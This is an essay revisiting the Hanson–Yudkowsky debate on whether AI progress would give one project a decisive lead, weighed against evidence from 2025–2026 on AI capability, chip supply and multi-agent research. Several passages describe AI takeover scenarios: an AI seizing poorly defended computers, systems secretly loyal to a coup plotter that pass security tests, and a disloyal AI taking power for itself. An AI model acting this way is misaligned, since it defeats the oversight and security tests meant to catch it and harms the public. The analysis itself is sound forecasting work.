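Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology and AI differed in how much sharing could achieve. He explained this in the comments on Hanson's 29 November post "Total Tech Wars", which complained that any new technology can be made to look like a war. If each side expects the other to seek total victory, neither will trade or share. Hanson preferred that firms pursue profits and let themselves become interdependent, because they expect other firms to do the same.

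Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology landscape:

- On a smooth landscape, nobody can dominate, even if the participants share nothing.
- On a somewhat steep landscape, a leader can dominate through compound interest if the participants keep their technology to themselves, but not if they share it.
- On a landscape with cliffs, or one where progress is naturally hard to share, a participant may be able to take over even after everyone has tried to share. It might make one further discovery, or leave the sharing agreement and go on watching what the others publish.

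Yudkowsky placed nanotechnology on the somewhat steep landscape and AI among the cliffs. Hanson's expectation that people will seldom choose self-sufficiency matters most on the steep landscape, where the outcome depends on their choices. Among the cliffs, he has to rely on his claim that isolated groups perform worse. Hanson replied that anyone who thinks a technology is far more likely than all earlier ones to produce a single winner needs "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not yet seen one.

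Yudkowsky gave much of his argument on 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He understood Hanson to be forecasting a large population of specialized AIs that would trade knowledge and skills and grow quickly as a group, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. He objected that a human ability such as biological research depends on many parts of the brain passing information to one another. Programmers could build a chess machine without all that, but he doubted that they could build an AI that was good at biological research yet unable to learn many other jobs. He compared such a specialized AI to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

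This is a reasonable argument against narrow machines, but it gives little reason to expect self-sufficiency. Human scientists have general minds and could have learned other jobs, yet they specialize and rely on one another's results. A general AI might do the same unless something made trade difficult.

Yudkowsky thought AIs would have trouble sharing cognitive content, his term for what an AI has learned, in the form it uses internally. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further thoughts on that concept, so neither can simply insert the other's thoughts into its own mind. He observed that programmers in 2008 sometimes shared databases of examples but hardly ever shared what a program had learned from them, because it was easier for each new program to learn again from the data. Improvements to an AI's code would also be hard to trade,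 because code written for one design would not fit another. These improvements, and any further improvements built on them, would therefore tend to stay where they were made.

Yudkowsky allowed that AIs of the same design might share what they had learned if their makers built a language for the purpose, and that superintelligent machines could probably overcome the difficulty of translation. He thought a really general algorithm might be worth selling, but that an AI able to understand and install one could already do AI research, so the local takeoff might have begun before such a market existed.

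Yudkowsky added that humans would be in trouble even if the AIs traded freely. People cannot install new algorithms in their brains, so they would be like a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. Economists hold that a less productive partner can still gain from trade by doing whatever it is least bad at. But trade has costs, and a machine that thinks thousands of times faster than a person might spend a year of its own time explaining a task and then get a slow, unreliable answer.

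In this scenario, the machines depend on one another but, as a group, do not need people. Hanson's case against locality does not cover this possibility, and he answered it with a separate argument about law. He wrote that AIs would rely on property rights and other institutions to keep peace among themselves, and would not want to threaten those institutions by exterminating humans. Yudkowsky thought the AIs would find it trivial to agree to exclude humans from the system. Hanson's forecast about locality could therefore be right even if an economy of mutually dependent AIs went badly for people.

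### Content and architecture

On 6 December, in "Shared AI Wins", Hanson replied that new technologies nearly always start with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, for example, once had supporters. He argued that the AI projects Yudkowsky found so different in design belonged to visionaries, and that firms selling software try much harder to match standards and share sources. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough for human-level intelligence, and wrote that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that share their improvements.

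Yudkowsky suggested that a human baby might be an example of raw data entering the right design. Hanson replied that babies also inherit expectations about which patterns matter, and have parents who direct their attention and tell them things. He argued that an AI would likewise have to inherit large parts of what humanity had already learned. Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn first from a small group of programmers and later from a huge pool of electronic data. It would not need its own chip plant, since he imagined it renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. He claimed that it would be able to innovate independently from some point onward, after it had absorbed a good deal of human knowledge using machines that other people had built.

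The next day, in "Wrapping Up", Hanson put the disagreement in terms of content and architecture. By content he meant a system's small modular features, a broader idea than Yudkowsky's cognitive content, and by architecture its most important and least modular features. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and most developers follow common standards and share what they have, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could get far ahead. One could if architecture mattered most and a few people could find a rapid series of deep insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was "nowhere near enough". In the AI research he had looked at, he saw endless variations on a few old architectures, with too little content.

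In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson guessed that a takeover would require an AI's capacity to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. As evidence, he said that human brains are slow and that evolution had put them together carelessly. He thought that correcting obvious flaws in how scientists think, such as clinging to silly ideas, might by itself speed up the cognitive part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

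Hanson was right about this. The flaws suggest that intelligence could exceed the human level, but they don't show how quickly anyone could find the improvements, or whether those would be in architecture or content. His own evidence had a similar weakness. It came from research in which no AI had done much of the work, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one does.

Simple arithmetic, which neither man used, shows how much a group's overall speedup depends on the share of the work it does for itself. Let *s* be that share, and suppose the group does its own part ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before. Its overall speed rises by a factor of 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/10). The last column of the table uses 1,000 instead of 10.

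| Share done in-house (*s*) | Total speed-up if in-house work is 10 times as fast | Total speed-up if in-house work is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 |

A group that does half the work can at most double its overall speed, however good its machines become. Doing 99% of the work rather than 90% makes a modest difference when the AI is moderately fast and an enormous one when it is very fast, because the few tasks that only outsiders can do then hold it back much more. Hanson expected *s* to stay small for any single project, because useful content comes from everywhere. Yudkowsky expected an AI to raise *s* by learning to do the outsiders' work, including the research that had produced the AI.

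The formula assumes that the group has to wait for the work done outside it. In his calculation about Engelbart, Yudkowsky instead added the contributions together, which assumes that a group can keep making its own discoveries while other people's arrive at the usual rate. On that assumption, a group that does half the work and speeds up its half tenfold makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast instead of 1.8, and there is no ceiling on the speedup. The formula fits a laboratory that needs a better chip before it can run its next experiment, but adding is more suitable if the laboratory can run a different experiment in the meantime.

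## How has the argument fared now that capable AI exists?

Hanson expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass a Turing test. Instead, single language models passed the test first, in 2025, and by late 2026 the best of them wrote software, did original mathematics and worked in large teams. But they run on chips that their developers buy from other companies, and no developer has stayed far ahead of the others for long.

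### General ability in one model

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the same experiment with 126 psychology students in San Diego and then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. A questioner exchanged text messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then picked the one that seemed human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be picked about half the time. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that questioners could spot a poor imitation.

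| Machine | Chosen as human by students | Chosen by Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

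In a Turing test, questioners judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over the real person, nearly three times in four, but only when it was told to play a character. The conversations had a median of eight messages, and most questioners made small talk. Passing for human in a brief chat is much easier than having the general ability that Hanson meant by Turing-test AI.

Later models are better evidence of that ability. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model underlying both versions settled two open questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and helped engineers with software migrations that they could not otherwise have managed. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that was good at biological research yet unable to learn many other jobs. The evidence favors him on general software. Hanson had described the commercial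 appeal of general software, but he was wrong about how soon companies would think it worth the trouble.

These models are broad because their makers train them on a vast amount of text that other people wrote. A model therefore starts a new job with much of the context that an older program needed from its surroundings. This resembles what Hanson argued in 2008, that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity had learned. Yudkowsky had also expected an AI to learn from a huge pool of electronic data, so this part of the outcome doesn't favor either view.

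Some systems have learned without that inheritance. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. It began with no knowledge of the board game Go and played better than any human three days later. Like the chess program in Hanson's argument, it has no power outside its game. Computer-checked mathematics is a wider field in which a program can also test its own work, but few of the skills that matter for a takeover can be checked so easily.

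### What a laboratory still buys

No AI company is close to supply independence. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the chipmaker's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data center sales to AI companies and the firms that rent computers to them. Nvidia in turn relies on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture its most advanced chips, and TSMC uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial source of the most advanced kind. Google designs its own AI chips but relies on other firms to make them. Data centers also need land, electricity and the consent of local governments.

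Even an AI company's own models use rented computers. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a project in which Claude designed proteins to attach to chosen molecules. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per molecule at Modal, a firm that rents out computers, enough for about 2,500 hours on an Nvidia chip. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI renting machines in this way, and he was right that it would not need its own chip plant.

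Relying on outside suppliers may become more expensive. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter Import AI, reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that computing could cost at least ten times as much in the coming years. Patel expects the price to fall again once robots do much of the work of making and running computers. If he is right, AI companies will have a strong commercial reason to produce more of their own supplies. That would be a harder test than any so far of Hanson's expectation that firms will seldom find this worthwhile.

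Forecasters disagree about when machines could maintain an industrial base without people. Cotra and Lee began their conversation after a public dispute about the date. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by a research institute that takes very fast growth seriously, expects rapid growth in physical production to start after rapid growth in machine intelligence and to go more slowly at first. It describes three stages:

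- AI systems direct human workers, who become more productive.
- Robots replace the workers, and factories run themselves.
- Nanotechnology allows very small machines to build almost any structure that physics permits.

Physical labor might eventually double in days. But in the first stage the machines still depend on human workers, and people have yet to build the industry that would let the machines operate without them.

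Most of the 1996 argument was about molecular manufacturing, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler. Hanson titled one of his messages in 2000 "No nanotech before AI", and that order has held so far.

Recent economics further supports Hanson's view that the parts of an economy hold one another back. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026), a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic since June 2026, models production as a set of interdependent tasks. Growth then depends on the "weak links", the tasks still done by people, who improve slowly. Jones notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and thinks growth could exceed 5% if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but still consider growth above 10% extremely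 unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They find 4–5% more reasonable for advanced economies.

Hanson has been right about supply so far. This gives his argument only limited support, because a company can lead in research while still depending on outside suppliers. National output is also a poor measure of danger, since a company could acquire a decisive ability to break into other people's computers in a year when the economy grew by 2%.

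### Do the gains stay in one company?

No company has a growing lead in the public rankings. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* that a Google model open only to selected users had taken first place on the firm's index. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the firm ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese and only some months behind.

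Rankings don't show a lead that a company keeps to itself, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. In its work on biology software, Anthropic used an unreleased research model to speed up more than thirty open-source programs by about four times on average, in under four weeks. Its released Mythos 5.1 had sped up seven such programs by at most two and a half times. The comparison is loose because the sets of programs differ, but it suggests that having the internal model is an advantage. Anthropic then published the faster code, and every laboratory in the field could use it.

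AI's effect on AI research matters more. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. PostTrainBench tests a further step, measuring how much an AI agent can improve an open-weight model with additional training. The best score rose from 9.9% for a model from September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August (Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). With more computing power, the top system trained models that, taken together, outperformed the human developers' tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model.

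A company called Intology built that top system, Locus, on Anthropic's Opus 5. Opus 5 alone scored 34.1%, and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 scored 41.8%. Intology had therefore bought a model from Anthropic, added its own methods, and beaten Anthropic's better model at improving models made by others. This is much more like the economy of specialists that Hanson described than like Yudkowsky's self-contained project. But the scores also show AI learning to do work that used to require outside researchers, which is how Yudkowsky expected a project to stop depending on them. Post-training a small model is only one part of AI research, and a project would need to automate much more before other people's discoveries stopped mattering.

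The record on innovation so far favors Hanson, but that could change quickly if companies became more secretive. The record comes from a period in which the leading companies have mostly wanted to sell what they make. In *Import AI 443* (2026), Clark describes a report by researchers who met in July 2025 to consider the automation of AI research and warned that it could lead to "strategic surprise". The local singularity that Hanson doubts would require a surprise of that kind.

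### A thousand specialists in one firm

Hanson's case against isolated groups depends partly on their size, because a few people cannot specialize as finely as a whole economy can. The ability to copy an AI weakens that argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed which pieces were ready to work on.

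A second team then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform or a researcher's direction. One agent led and 999 helped, each on its own virtual machine, and they claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. This is a division of labor inside a single company, with more workers than many research institutes have. The team used about 2 billion output tokens (fragments of text), which would cost only about $80,000 at the list price of Fable 5.2.

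The price supports both sides of the argument, since any competitor with $80,000 can hire a similar team. The agents also had a great deal of outside help. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, volunteers had built the library of formal mathematics that the agents used, and Columbia researchers had helped design the platform for the first run. The second team could not reach the internet, but it had this earlier work to draw on and began with 47 results from the first team.

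The experiment also bears on the 2008 dispute about trade between AIs. Yudkowsky thought AIs would have difficulty sharing cognitive content. These agents avoided that difficulty by exchanging written proofs and notes, although it helped that they all ran the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they are long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. AI systems are currently better suited to dividing labor as a firm does than as a market does. That is awkward for Hanson, whose forecast relied on specialized AIs trading with one another.

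### Taking over what one depends on

A group might also gain power without becoming self-sufficient. In 1999 Blenkinsop pointed to military coups, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the idea for AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They write in their summary that even dictators today rely on others to maintain their power. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse orders, so anyone planning a coup has to win over many people.

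The report argues that advanced AI could remove this need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to him, including military robots that pass security tests before they reach the army. A few people might also get exclusive use of systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects the most likely plotters, and thinks even established democracies are at risk.

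Such plotters would not need their own chip plants, and their research could depend on discoveries from all over the world. They would need control of the machines at the right moment. Afterward, they could run the country's existing economy and keep trading with its neighbors. A coup would win them less than a local singularity would, one country instead of the world, but a country with a large army and most of the leading AI companies would still be a considerable prize.

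The main objection is that the plotters may not be able to control the AI. A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to keep it in check as it does. This gives a prudent plotter good reason to hesitate, but everyone else would lose their government whether the plotter or the AI ended up in power.

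Another difficulty is that exclusive access may not last. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that rivals, and eventually open models, will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. In Hanson's account, the spread of technology protects people because it keeps any one group from getting far ahead. But the spread of this hacking ability also reduces the number of people needed to disable a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment.

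Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument remains a forecast, but it identifies a danger that Hanson's reasoning about autarky doesn't rule out. Interdependence makes it hard for one laboratory to outgrow the rest of the world, but it also gives great power to whoever controls a few important institutions.

### What the two men have said since

Hanson's view has hardly changed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would know more about the problem later. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), a podcast with Richard Hanania, he argued that firms are already a kind of superintelligence and that they improve slowly. He has continued to put the chance of a foom at well under 1%, because it requires too many unlikely assumptions to be true at once. In 2024 he debated Liron Shapira,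 who intended *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* to be the authoritative sequel to Hanson's exchange with Yudkowsky.

Hanson doubts that a takeoff would be local more than he doubts that it would be fast. In a passage that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expects the world economy to enter a transition some time in the next few centuries and, after about a decade, to double every few months or faster. That is much faster growth than Moll and Imas foresee, though they are forecasting a much nearer period.

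Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalize, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He added that a system might therefore pass the human level without first rewriting itself, a step he had once thought necessary. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, still expected AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to AI far beyond that level.

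Yudkowsky has a good case that he was right about generality, but the reasons he gives support him less on locality. If progress comes largely from computing power, it depends on something companies must buy in enormous quantities from an international industry. In 2008 he imagined an AI that learned from a small group of programmers. The actual projects employ thousands of people, raise billions of dollars and sell their products worldwide, as Hanson would have expected of any important technology.

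No foom has yet taken place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's description, in which a system that had gone through one could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades to develop. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still expects something similar, complains in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that most of his colleagues place the idea somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". It is too early to call it falsified, because Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once an AI can do most of the research that produces better AI, and the laboratories are only now approaching that point.
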